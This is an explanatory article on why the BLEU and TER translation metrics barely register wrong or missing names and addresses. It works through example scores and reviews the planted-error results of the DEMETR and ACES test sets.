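# Why BLEU and TER miss errors in names and addresses, and when people must check machine translation

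## What do BLEU and TER measure, and what is a named-entity error?

Machine translation is the translation of text by software. Developers change their systems constantly, and after each change they need to know whether the translations got better or worse. Bilingual readers can tell them, but readers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Since the early 2000s, developers have therefore relied mostly on automatic metrics. A human translates a set of test sentences once, and a program then compares the system's output with the human translation and scores their similarity.

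The source is the text to be translated, the output is the system's translation, and the reference is the human translation. A segment is the unit of scoring, usually one sentence or a short paragraph.

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which a team at IBM introduced in 2002, became the standard metric of this kind. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues argued that it was practical because the references are a one-time expense and each evaluation takes seconds. They also compared its scores with those of twenty judges, who marked five English translations of each of 50 Chinese sentences, three by machines and two by human translators. BLEU correlated with the marks at 0.99 for judges who read only English and at 0.96 for bilingual ones. These correlations are strikingly high, but they come from only five translators, human and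 machine, and compare each one's average score rather than scores for single sentences.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU scores and 74.3% relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation. BLEU is still used for languages that newer metrics serve poorly. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of machine translation for Ghanaian languages, reports BLEU so that its results can be compared with earlier work on African languages. Some researchers also treat a BLEU score as a sign that a translation is fit for use. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) fitted scores to a small human evaluation of seven samples and estimated that a usable translation needs a BLEU score of at least about 23.5.

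### BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then combines the four shares and applies a penalty if the output is too short. With c for the length of the output in words and r for the length of the reference:

```
p_n  = matching n-grams (clipped) / all n-grams in the output,  n = 1 to 4

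BP   = 1               if c > r
BP   = exp(1 - r/c)    if c ≤ r

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)
```

If the reference is "she left the house very quickly" and the output is "she left the house very fast", the output matches five of its six single words, four of its five two-word runs, three of its four three-word runs and two of its three four-word runs. The product of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 is 1/3, and its fourth root (the geometric mean of the four shares) is 0.76. The two sentences are the same length, so there is no length penalty, and the BLEU score is 76.0 out of 100.

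BLEU uses clipping to limit credit for repeated words and a brevity penalty (BP) to lower the scores of short outputs. Without clipping, an output that repeated "the" six times would have a perfect single-word share, since "the" occurs in the reference. Clipping caps the matches for a word at the number of times it occurs in the reference, here once, so the share drops to 1/6. The output "she left the house" matches perfectly at every length but has four words to the reference's six, so BP is exp(1 − 6/4), or 0.61, and BLEU is 60.7.

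### TER

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) proposed a measure that is easier to explain to outsiders. It measures how much editing would be needed to turn the output into the reference.

```
TER = number of edits / number of words in the reference
```

An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or the shift of a block of consecutive words to another place. Every edit counts as 1, no matter how long the shifted block is or how far it moves. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. When there are several references, TER counts the edits needed to match the nearest one and divides by the average reference length. A lower score is better. Finding the smallest possible number of edits is intractable when shifts are allowed, so the program uses a greedy search. It repeatedly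 makes the shift that most reduces the remaining edits until no shift helps, then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions still needed.

Both scores for several outputs, against the same six-word reference, come out as follows (TER as a percentage):

| Output | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| she left the house very quickly | 100 | 0 |
| she left the house very fast | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| she left the house very late | 76.0 | 16.7 |
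| very quickly she left the house | 60.4 | 16.7 |
| she left the house | 60.7 | 33.3 |
| she left the building very quickly | 0 | 16.7 |

"Fast" and "late" score alike, though only "fast" keeps the meaning. A harmless change of word order lowers BLEU more than the wrong word does. "Building" brings BLEU to zero because it replaces a word in the middle of the sentence, leaving no four-word run that matches the reference.

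### Pooled and single-segment scores

That zero is one reason developers rarely compute BLEU on a single sentence. When they do, the software usually replaces a zero count with a small positive value, a technique called smoothing. The standard procedure is to add up the matches in all segments and divide by the total number of n-grams in those segments. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths. TER for a test set is likewise usually the total number of edits divided by the total number of reference words.

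Pooling does not give the same answer as averaging. Suppose a test set consists of our sentence twice, and the system produces "fast" the first time and "building" the second. The pooled shares are 10/12, 7/10, 4/8 and 2/6, which makes a BLEU of 55.8. The average of the two separate scores is 38.0. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level*, set out the difference in a simplified form, with m for the matches in segment i and w for its n-grams:

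```
pooled   = (m_1 + ... + m_k) / (w_1 + ... + w_k)
averaged = (m_1/w_1 + ... + m_k/w_k) / k
```

In the pooled version, a segment's weight is proportional to its length, so a five-word address line in a 20,000-word test set carries one four-thousandth of the weight. Of 345 papers that Cavalin and colleagues inspected, only one averaged BLEU over segments. They also report that pooled and averaged BLEU correlate at only 0.48 across 492 system outputs, which looks too low. In their own cross-check, the mean pooled score over 1,000 resamplings of each test set should be close to the ordinary pooled score, but the two correlated at only 0.53. These doubts don't affect the weighting by length, which follows from the formula.

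A single segment can have little effect on a BLEU score. Marie and colleagues took the output of two strong systems from the 2020 round of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and replaced the last sentence with an empty line. BLEU stayed at 25.5 for one system and 36.6 for the other.

BLEU scores also depend on the settings used to compute them. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same outputs using several common ways of splitting text into words and found differences of up to 1.8 points. Adding a second reference translation raised one English–Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Two BLEU scores are comparable only if they use the same test set, references and settings.

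### What the formulas leave out

BLEU and TER both compare the words in a machine translation with the words in one or more reference translations. Neither formula uses the source text or accounts for what a word refers to.

Because of the first omission, all words count equally. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) points out that dropping a content word lowers the BLEU score no more than dropping "of" or "the". It also notes that a word with no match in the reference could be replaced with any other unmatched word without changing the score. In one of its examples, "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken".

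TER has the same limitation, as its inventors said. In their example, the reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the output reads "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the output into the reference takes four edits over thirteen words, a TER of 31%. Three edits reverse rewording that loses no meaning (the moved "this week" and the two words of "the Saudis"), and the fourth restores the missing "American". Snover and colleagues then asked annotators to write, for each output, the nearest fluent sentence with the right meaning, and counted the edits needed to reach that sentence instead. The edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, so about a third of what TER had counted as error was acceptable variation in wording.

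BLEU and TER also leave out the source, so they treat the reference as correct even when it is wrong. If the reference has the wrong name, they penalize an output with the right one. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined nine sets of WMT annotations from 2022 to 2024 in which trained annotators had marked errors in both the human references and the machine output. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. In the three sets with a separate category for names, names accounted for 2.6%, 7.4% and 14.7% of the errors.

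Other metrics avoid some of these limits. chrF is a string metric like BLEU and TER, but it compares runs of characters instead of words, so a nearly correct word form gets partial credit. Learned metrics such as COMET, xCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings. According to *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024), the default version of COMET was trained on ratings collected at WMT from 2017 to 2020. Quality estimation metrics such as COMET-Kiwi score the output against the source, without a reference. References are still useful, because established reference-based metrics still beat large language models at scoring individual segments in the 2025 results reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025).

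### Kinds of named-entity error

A named entity is an expression that refers to one particular thing, such as a person, place, organisation or address. A named-entity error occurs when a translation omits a name or address, changes it, replaces it with another, or writes it in a form readers would not recognise.

The simplest named-entity error is omission. Callison-Burch and colleagues quote a machine translation from a 2005 evaluation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". All four reference translations begin with the man's name, Orejuela. Fifteen of the output's eighteen words and punctuation marks still match the references.

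Alteration gets letters or digits in a name wrong, as when "14 Mill Lane" becomes "41 Mill Lane". Replacement substitutes a different name of the same kind. For example, in a task on detecting critical errors, WMT paired a Portuguese sentence giving a statistic about women on European company boards with a translation that was in faultless English but referred to US boards. Critical errors are those that could mislead readers with consequences for health, safety, money or the law.

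A system may also translate a name as an ordinary word. "Frau Schneider hat angerufen" means "Mrs Schneider phoned", but a system that treats *Schneider* as the word for a trade could produce "the tailor phoned".

Transliteration, the respelling of a name in another script, can also introduce errors. Houston is written Хьюстон in Russian, and converting that back to the Latin alphabet letter by letter gives "Khyuston", which few English readers would recognize as Houston. But many names have several accepted spellings. Papineni and colleagues, who tested a separate score for names alongside BLEU, found that even human translators rendered names identically only about 80% of the time from French and Spanish, and around 60% from Arabic and Chinese. A name that differs from the reference is therefore an error only if the reader can't tell who or what it refers to.

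The last kind does not fit the definition neatly, because every name is present and correctly spelled but has the wrong role, as when "Jordan accused Iran" becomes "Iran accused Jordan". A real case is similar. The reference said that Iran's Kharazi would boycott a conference after King Abdullah II of Jordan accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system's output included Kharazi, Abdullah and Iran, but it omitted the boycott and said that someone "stood accused Iran of interfering". Two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for meaning. Another system's output, which kept the roles correct, got 5 and 4, although it had fewer single-word matches with the references (24 against 27) and misspelled Kharazi as "Kharrazi".

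### Why addresses are harder

An address contains several named entities, which a translation system has to treat differently. For example, a system might have to translate this German address into English: Anna Schneider, Lindenstraße 14, Hinterhaus, 50674 Köln, Deutschland. It must copy the person's name, the house number and the postcode exactly. It must also copy the street name, because "Linden Street", though a correct translation, would not match the street sign. *Deutschland* should become "Germany", because a sorting office abroad has to read it. *Köln* can stay or become "Cologne". *Hinterhaus*, the building behind the one on the street, should be translated for a visitor from abroad but kept in German for the postman. Copying the whole address would therefore cause fewer errors than translating all of it, but would still leave *Deutschland* wrong.

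All the parts of an address also have to be right. If a system gets each of six parts right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole address right only about 74% of the time. BLEU and TER give partial credit for the parts that match, even when a wrong house number would keep the letter from arriving.

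## How far does a wrong or missing name move the score?

BLEU and TER both count a wrong name as a mismatch, but neither measures how much the name matters. Hermjakob, Knight and Daumé (2008), in *Name Translation in Statistical Machine Translation*, observed that losing a name worsens the score no more than losing a comma or a "the". This is exactly right for TER if the name is a single word, but only roughly right for BLEU, where the effect also depends on the word's position and a missing comma can lower the score more than a wrong city.

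### One sentence, four outputs

Suppose the reference translation reads, "Please send the signed form to Maria Keller at 14 Linden Street, Graz, before the end of this month." If each punctuation mark counts as a word, the sentence has 22 words, 21 two-word runs, 20 three-word runs and 19 four-word runs.

The first output is identical except that the house number is 41. The wrong number spoils one single word, two two-word runs, three three-word runs and four four-word runs, ten n-grams in all:

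```
BLEU = 100 × (21/22 × 19/21 × 17/20 × 15/19)^(1/4) = 87.3
TER  = 1/22 = 4.5%
```

The second output leaves out "Graz" and the comma after it. All 20 remaining words occur in the reference, as do all 19 two-word runs, since the reference also has a comma before "before". Of the longer runs, 17 of 18 three-word runs and 15 of 17 four-word runs match. These four shares alone would give a BLEU score of 95.5, but the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 22/20) or 0.905, lowers it to 86.5. TER counts two edits, for a score of 9.1%.

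The third output is a faithful paraphrase: "Please return the signed form to Maria Keller at 14 Linden Street, Graz, by the end of the month." Because of clipping, the third "the" doesn't count as a match. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 19/22, 15/21, 12/20 and 10/19, which give a BLEU of 66.4. The output needs three edits to match the reference, which gives a TER of 13.6%.

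A fourth output keeps the reference's wording but sends the form to Anna Huber at number 41.

| Output | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| 41 instead of 14 | 87.3 | 4.5 |
| "Graz," left out | 86.5 | 9.1 |
| Anna Huber at 41 instead of Maria Keller at 14 | 73.4 | 13.6 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 66.4 | 13.6 |

Only the paraphrase gives the reader the right person and the full address, yet it has the lowest BLEU score. On TER it ties for last with the output that has the wrong person at the wrong house, because TER counts three wrong words in each. BLEU scores the paraphrase lower because its three harmless changes are spread through the sentence and spoil more runs of words. The errors in the name and number stand close together, so they spoil many of the same runs. The parts of an address usually stand side by side, so BLEU tends to penalise errors in them less than the same number of scattered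 changes.

The comparison makes the metrics look slightly worse than they are, because it sets three harmless changes against one wrong number. With only one harmless change, "by" for "before", the output would score 87.3 BLEU and 4.5% TER, the same as with the wrong house number. A second harmless change would rank the usable translation below the useless one, and translators working independently rarely differ in only one word.

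The cost of an error also depends on the length of the sentence. If one word is wrong, with at least three words on either side of it, and everything else matches the reference, the four shares simplify to a formula in the number of words, L:

```
BLEU = 100 × [ (L − 5)(L − 7) / (L(L − 2)) ]^(1/4)
TER  = 1/L
```

A wrong house number sends a letter to the wrong house however long the sentence is, but it affects the scores less in longer sentences. BLEU is 65.8 in a sentence of ten words, 87.3 in one of 22 and 94.8 in one of 50, while TER falls from 10% to 4.5% and then 2%.

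### Position in the line

The effect of position is clearest in short texts. The address label "14 Linden Street, 8010 Graz" has six words, counting the comma, and only three sequences of four words. If one word is wrong, the BLEU score can vary widely depending on which word it is, while TER stays at one edit in six.

| Change to the label | BLEU | BLEU, smoothed | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 instead of 14 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 16.7 |
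| Linz instead of Graz | 76.0 | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| 8020 instead of 8010 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 16.7 |
| Road instead of Street | 0 | 38.0 | 16.7 |
| Comma left out | 0 | 40.9 | 16.7 |

The house number and the city are at the ends of the label, so each belongs to only one run of each length. "Street" and the comma are in the middle and belong to more runs. Leaving out the comma would not delay Maria Keller's letter, but that label scores zero, while the label that sends her letter to another city scores 76.

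The third column uses the smoothing rule of sacreBLEU, the scoring program that Post released in 2018. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) explains the rule. The first run length without any match counts as half a match, the next one as a quarter, and so on. For "Road", the four shares become 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 1/6. Smoothing removes the zeros but leaves the order of the labels almost unchanged, and the missing comma still scores far below the wrong city.

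Sentences in which two names trade places are a harder test, because every word is correct. Take the reference "Maria Keller owes Anna Huber 500 euros." and two outputs:

| Output | BLEU, smoothed | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Huber owes Maria Keller 500 euros. | 31.2 | 25.0 |
| Anna Huber is owed 500 euros by Maria Keller. | 15.1 | 62.5 |

The first output makes the creditor the debtor. All eight of its words match the reference, as do four of its seven two-word runs, and TER needs two shifts to correct it. The second output is correct but uses the passive voice. Three of its ten words have no match, no run longer than two words matches, and TER needs one shift, three deletions and one insertion. BLEU severely lowers the score of the swapped sentence, but it lowers the score of the correct sentence even more. A developer who looked only at the swapped sentence's score might wrongly conclude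 that BLEU had caught the error.

### Spelling variants and wrong names

Both metrics count a word as either a match or not. If the reference is "The embassy in Kiev will reopen on Monday.", an output with "Kyiv", now the usual English spelling, has one wrong token out of nine, counting the period, and so does an output with "Paris".

| Output | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| The embassy in Kyiv will reopen on Monday. | 59.7 | 11.1 |
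| The embassy in Paris will reopen on Monday. | 59.7 | 11.1 |
| The embassy in will reopen on Monday. | 61.0 | 11.1 |

The tie is exact, an example of the free substitution that Callison-Burch and colleagues illustrated with "black" and "helicopters". In this situation, replacing "Kyiv" with "Paris" changes neither score. BLEU and TER also penalize "Keler" for "Keller" as much as "Huber", though most readers would recognize the intended name.

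The third line scores highest, although it leaves out the city and is ungrammatical. Omitting a word normally leaves the same matches as using a wrong word, but the output has one fewer run of each length, so the matching share at each length is slightly larger. Here the shares alone give 69.1, and the brevity penalty removes most of the advantage. Over a whole test set, a system can drop names without incurring the penalty if its output is wordy elsewhere.

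A careful reference does not always prevent such ties, because professional translators also get names wrong. Hermjakob and colleagues print four human translations of an Arabic sentence listing composers. One has "Shumann" and "Rakmaninov" and omits Mozart; another has "Schopen" and "Brokofien". If the first were the reference, an output with the correct "Schumann" would score no better than one with "Wagner". The four translators each rendered between 85.0% and 91.8% of names correctly, in a sample of 1,730 names from 637 sentences. Taguchi and colleagues found a similar case in a widely used test set, where the Japanese reference gives the London place name Aldwych a final "k" sound instead of the usual "ch". An output with the usual Japanese spelling would not match it.

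Several references help if one of them contains the variant. With a second reference containing "Kyiv", the first embassy sentence would score 100, breaking the tie. But someone would have to include the variant, deliberately or by chance, for every name in the test set.

BLEU is also sensitive to the form of a name outside constructed examples. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU was the only metric they tested that penalized a harmless change in how a name was written, such as removing the space in "Zhong Yong". However, it did not reliably penalize an error that changed a duke to a king.

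### Ten wrong names in a thousand sentences

Each of these errors changes a pooled score far less. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences of 22 words, and a system's output has the same length. If the output has 14,300 matching words (a share of 0.65), 8,400 matching two-word runs (0.40), 5,400 three-word runs (0.27) and 3,610 four-word runs (0.19), its BLEU score is 34.0.

Now let k of the sentences each have one correct one-word name replaced with a wrong one. Each replacement destroys at most one, two, three and four matches of the respective lengths, so the new score is at least

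```
BLEU_new = BLEU_old × [ (1 − k/14300) × (1 − 2k/8400)
                        × (1 − 3k/5400) × (1 − 4k/3610) ]^(1/4)
```

and TER rises by k edits in 22,000 words.

| Sentences with a wrong name | Largest possible loss in BLEU | Rise in TER (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 0.45 |

These BLEU losses are upper limits, because they occur only if every run containing the name matched before the error. If runs containing a correct name match only as often as runs containing any other matching word, ten wrong names lower BLEU by about 0.07.

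Post found that the choice of settings alone can move BLEU by about ten times as much as 0.17 points. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct comparison. It uses 6,530 pairs of systems that people had also evaluated, and estimates how often the system with the higher BLEU score was also the one people rated higher, for each size of BLEU difference. At a difference of 0.27 points, BLEU and the human ratings agreed half the time, which is no better than chance. Agreement reached 60% at 0.78 points, 70% at 1.39 and 80% at 2.34, and it never reached 90%.

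The drop from ten wrong names therefore falls below the coin-toss level, and the drop from fifty is just above the 60% mark. To lose 1.39 points, the system would have to get a name wrong in at least 82 of the 1,000 sentences. At that rate, about one letter in twelve would go to the wrong person or town, and the office sending them would notice well before the developers did.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports similar results for the systems entered at WMT in 2019. When two systems had a statistically significant difference of up to three BLEU points, human raters found no significant difference in quality in more than half of the pairs. The raters also judged one system better in half of the pairs for which BLEU showed no significant difference. Developers therefore have reason to disregard small differences in BLEU, even though some of them occur alongside a real difference in quality.

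One objection to this comparison is that Kocmi and colleagues' thresholds come from systems that differed in many ways at once, while the outputs in the calculation differ only in ten names. BLEU ranks such a pair correctly, however small the gap, and a significance test would usually confirm the ranking. The standard test redraws the 1,000 sentences at random many times, allowing repeats, and counts how often each system scores higher. A redraw leaves out all ten damaged sentences only about once in 23,000 times, so the better system almost always scores higher. Kocmi and colleagues also found BLEU much more dependable for comparing successive versions of one system than for comparing unrelated systems. A two-point gain agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time for successive versions and about 55% of the time for unrelated systems.

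But two real systems, or even two versions of the same one, seldom differ only in how they translate names. They also choose different synonyms and order phrases differently, and a synonym in the middle of a sentence can affect the score as much as a wrong name. Suppose system A gets ten names right that system B gets wrong, but B uses the reference's word in eleven other places where A uses an equally good synonym. If the surrounding words match equally well, B has the higher BLEU score and the lower TER. Callison-Burch and colleagues accordingly listed tracking improvements that occur only rarely in a test set as an unsuitable use of BLEU. In most test sets, better handling of unusual surnames or foreign addresses would be such an improvement.

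Hermjakob and colleagues added a component for respelling Arabic names in English to a translation system. The share of names the system got right rose from 87.8% to 89.7%, or 33 more of the 1,730. BLEU, which they measured on a different set of 1,491 sentences, rose by 0.26 points, from 50.70 to 50.96. If names were equally frequent in that set, the component corrected about 77 of them there. The researchers reported the BLEU result as a sign that the component had not harmed overall quality, and a difference that small can support little more than that.

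### What copied names earn

If names count as ordinary words, a system should also earn credit for names even when it translates nothing else. Taguchi and colleagues tested this on FLORES+, a collection of English sentences with human translations into more than 200 languages. They had a language model, GPT-4o, list the names in each English sentence, and used that list as the "translation" into every language in the collection with a Latin-based alphabet. They added the word "dummy" 50 times after each list so that the brevity penalty would not reduce the score to almost zero.

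These outputs had an average BLEU score of 0.29 out of 100, and the score was above zero in every language tested. Taguchi and colleagues conclude that copying names raises a system's score on the benchmark, but the effect is small. Their systems for translating English into Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, scored between 1.65 and 10.97 on the same collection, so 0.29 would matter only near the bottom of that range. Some of the score may also come from dates rather than names, since the example in their instructions to GPT-4o listed both, and a numeral such as "4" looks the same in many languages.

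On the other hand, the 50 extra words keep the score low, because each one enlarges the denominator of every share. For the letter to Maria Keller, a sentence unusually full of names, the bare list "Maria Keller 14 Linden Street Graz" has a smoothed BLEU of 2.8. Adding 50 dummy words raises it to 3.2, while adding only 16, just enough to match the reference's length, raises it to 8.5. That last output has the complete address but no mention of a form, a signature or a deadline.

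## Do tests with planted name errors confirm this?

Researchers can check such calculations on real translations by planting a single error and seeing whether the score gets worse. Two large test sets do this: *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) alters translations into English in 35 ways, and *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains examples from 146 language pairs. BLEU and TER scores usually get worse when a wrong name is the only change. But when the correct translation is also worded differently from the reference, BLEU often gives the wrong translation a better score.

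The age of these tests matters only for the learned metrics. BLEU and TER are fixed formulas, so the same sentences and settings would give the same scores today. Developers retrain and replace learned metrics, and the figures below for COMET and similar metrics describe models from 2022 or earlier.

### One error in an otherwise identical sentence

DEMETR has about 31,000 examples. Karpinska and colleagues took 100 sentences in each of ten languages, including French, Polish, Hindi and Japanese, all with references of 15 to 25 words. They translated the sentences into English with Google Translate, corrected any critical errors, and made altered copies with one mistake each. One set swaps a name for another of the same type, so Stephen Colbert becomes John Oliver. Another omits a name, leaving phrases like "imported into this country from are duty free". A third has wrong but plausible numbers,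 such as 1997 for 1979. All three kinds of error count as critical, the most serious of the test's three grades.

Fourteen metrics scored the original translations and the altered copies. A metric's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the original gets the better score. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the metrics. BLEURT-20 is a learned metric like COMET, and COMET-QE is an early quality estimation metric. BERTScore and Prism also use neural networks but are not trained on human ratings.

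| Metric | All critical errors | Replaced name | Omitted name | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 90.5 | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| TER | 72.6 | 83.8 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| chrF2 | 91.3 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Prism | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| COMET | 96.2 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 80.4 |
| COMET-QE | 84.5 | 85.4 | 91.3 | 53.2 |

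BLEU failed to penalise a replaced name in about one pair in ten, and TER in about one in six. For omitted names, the failure rate rose to a fifth for BLEU and more than a quarter for TER.

These failures include ties, where a metric gives both translations the same score and gets no credit. Some ties occur when neither name matches the reference, as with "Kyiv" and "Paris".

TER can also produce a tie when the correct name occurs in the reference but in a different position. Suppose the reference is "Prices fell in Graz." and the output is "Graz saw prices fall." TER counts four edits for this output and four for "Linz saw prices fall.", because moving "Graz" to the right place counts as much as replacing it. Smoothed BLEU does fall when "Linz" replaces "Graz", since it gives credit for a matching word anywhere in the sentence. This may be one reason for TER's lower accuracy.

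Omitting a name that doesn't match the reference translation can raise the BLEU score, as in the embassy example. The accuracy figures also include these cases as failures.

Replaced names are still easier for both metrics to detect than the average critical error. When a word became its opposite, such as "pain" becoming "pleasure", BLEU fell in only 65.4% of pairs and TER got worse in 64.9%. Names are probably easier because translators can choose among several ordinary words but usually write a name in one way. The name in the machine translation tends to match the reference, so replacing it removes a match. A minor error can be even easier to detect. When the last word of a sentence appeared four times in a row, BLEU fell in 95.7% of pairs and TER got worse in 95.2%.

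chrF2, a version of chrF, did much better than BLEU and TER on names, since it gives "Kyiv" partial credit for resembling "Kiev". COMET did about as well on names, but it failed to penalise a wrong number in a fifth of the pairs, nearly twice as often as BLEU. COMET-QE was barely better than a coin toss on numbers. A developer who used either of these two versions to check addresses could have overlooked many wrong house numbers and postcodes.

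### Detecting an error and weighting it

Accuracy shows only whether a score got worse, so a drop of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a drop of fifty points. To measure the size of the drop, Karpinska and colleagues compared it with the drop caused by an empty output:

```
z = (score of original − score of altered copy)
    / (score of original − score of empty output)
```

A ratio of 0 means that the error made no difference to the score, and a ratio of 1 means that it lowered the score as much as deleting the whole translation. The researchers averaged the ratio over all sentences with the same kind of error. Across the learned metrics, the average ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 for a wrong number and from 0.086 to 0.72 for a word repeated four times, which is a minor error. For COMET-QE, the average was 0.16 for a replaced name and 0.41 for two neighbouring words swapped.

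The same ratio is easy to work out for BLEU and TER, since an empty output has a BLEU score of 0 and a TER of 100%. The faithful paraphrase of the letter about Maria Keller's form had a BLEU score of 66.4 and a TER of 13.6%. Two further changes to that paraphrase give:

| Change to the paraphrase | BLEU | z for BLEU | z for TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 instead of 14 | 51.8 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| "document" instead of "form" | 53.8 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

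The wrong house number worsens both scores, but a harmless synonym worsens the BLEU score almost as much and the TER score by the same amount.

The test statistics published with DEMETR also suggest that BLEU and TER penalize a replaced name less than some other errors. From these statistics and the number of sentences, we can calculate the average change in standard deviations of the sentence scores. Replacing a name lowered BLEU by about 0.38 standard deviations, while putting the whole sentence in lower case, a minor error, lowered it by 0.63. TER worsened by 0.39 for a replaced name and by 0.62 for a word repeated four times.

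For a developer comparing two systems, how much a metric penalizes an error matters more than whether it detects the error, because the two outputs also differ in wording, and those differences can affect the score more than a wrong name does.

### When the wrong translation copies the reference

ACES tests this more directly. Each of its 36,476 examples has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric should give the good translation the higher score. The two translations may differ in much more than the error.

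The test for names and numbers has three levels. Amrhein and colleagues designed it because most neural metrics had performed well on changed numbers in a 2021 WMT test that left the rest of the sentence the same. They used software to find people's names, then replaced whole names or changed single letters. They also replaced whole numbers or changed single digits. In their example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." At every level, the incorrect translation has "Garza" instead of "Madonna", but the rest of the wording differs between levels. The BLEU scores below are calculated with the formula, using smoothing.

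| Level | Good translation | BLEU | Incorrect translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | 51.3 | The good translation with "Garza" | 45.2 |
| 2 | The same as at level 1 | 51.3 | The reference with "Garza" | 80.0 |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | 8.9 | The reference with "Garza" | 80.0 |

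At level 1, BLEU ranks the two translations correctly. At levels 2 and 3, the incorrect translation copies the reference except for one word, while the good translation paraphrases it. BLEU scores the incorrect translation 29 points higher at level 2 and 71 points higher at level 3. TER also ranks the translations wrongly at both levels. The copy with "Garza" needs only one edit to match the reference, while the good translation at level 3 needs at least seven.

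Amrhein and colleagues summarise each metric's results with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

```
τ = (correct rankings − wrong rankings) / (correct rankings + wrong rankings)
```

Ties count as wrong rankings here too. A metric that ranks half the pairs correctly scores 0. The results below are averages for a group of tests that includes errors in names, numbers, dates and units of measurement, as well as nonsense words. The last column converts each correlation into a percentage of correct rankings.

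| Metric | τ | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.420 | 29% |
| chrF | −0.137 | 43% |
| COMET-20 | 0.016 | 51% |
| COMET-22 | 0.461 | 73% |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.493 | 75% |
| MetricX, best version | 0.713 | 86% |

BLEU had the lowest result of the 24 metrics compared, at 29%, but that figure is not its accuracy on names alone. The comparison did not include TER. The difference between COMET-20 and COMET-22 shows how quickly results for learned metrics go out of date.

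Amrhein and colleagues averaged the results for the three levels over groups of neural metrics. As the incorrect translation came closer to the reference and the good one moved away from it, the average correlation fell much more steeply for metrics that use a reference than for those that don't. Neural metrics that use a reference therefore share some of BLEU's weakness, although they can recognise many paraphrases.

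In another ACES test, the incorrect translations have nearly all the right words, but some are in the wrong places. One reference says that a man was an invited spokesman in Toronto in 1924, in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936. The incorrect translation keeps most of this wording but swaps Oslo and Zurich. The good translation calls him a guest speaker and lists the three years before the three cities. By the BLEU formula, the incorrect translation scores 57.7 and the good one scores 11.7 with smoothing. On this test, the neural metrics that use a reference had an average correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.23 for those that don't.

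BLEU does much better when the two translations share their wording. ACES has 100 examples in which the incorrect German translation translates a name that should stay in English. For example, the song "The Toxic Waltz" becomes "Der Toxische Walzer". The rest of the sentence is the same in both translations. BLEU's correlation on these examples was 0.60, which means it ranked 80% of the pairs correctly.

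KG-BERTScore, which combines BERTScore with a separate component that matches names between the source and the output, had the highest overall score on ACES. But on the group of tests that includes names and numbers, it scored 0.387, lower than COMET-22. Amrhein and colleagues warn against using the overall score to choose a best metric.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

The researchers' software replaced Madonna with Garza, a name it picked from a list, but no translation system is likely to make that error. This hardly matters for BLEU, because any unmatched one-word name has the same effect on its score. Learned metrics, however, may detect an implausible name more easily than a believable one, so their good results on replaced names in DEMETR may overstate how well they detect the errors that real systems make.

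The other objection is that planted errors come one at a time, while real translations often have several. Amrhein and colleagues raise this too, and in many of their tests the good translation also contains errors, though fewer or less serious ones. In DEMETR, the original machine translations may also contain minor errors, but the altered copy differs from the original in only one respect, which makes them easier to compare than translations from two real systems. BLEU would therefore probably do worse in ordinary use than its 90.5% for replaced names.

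Levels 2 and 3 of ACES err in the opposite direction, since no real system reproduces the reference word for word except for one name. In practice both outputs differ from the reference, and the one with the wrong name may be closer to it or further away. Neither test measures how often BLEU ranks such a pair wrongly, but together they show that the similarity of the surrounding words can decide the ranking, as the formula predicts.

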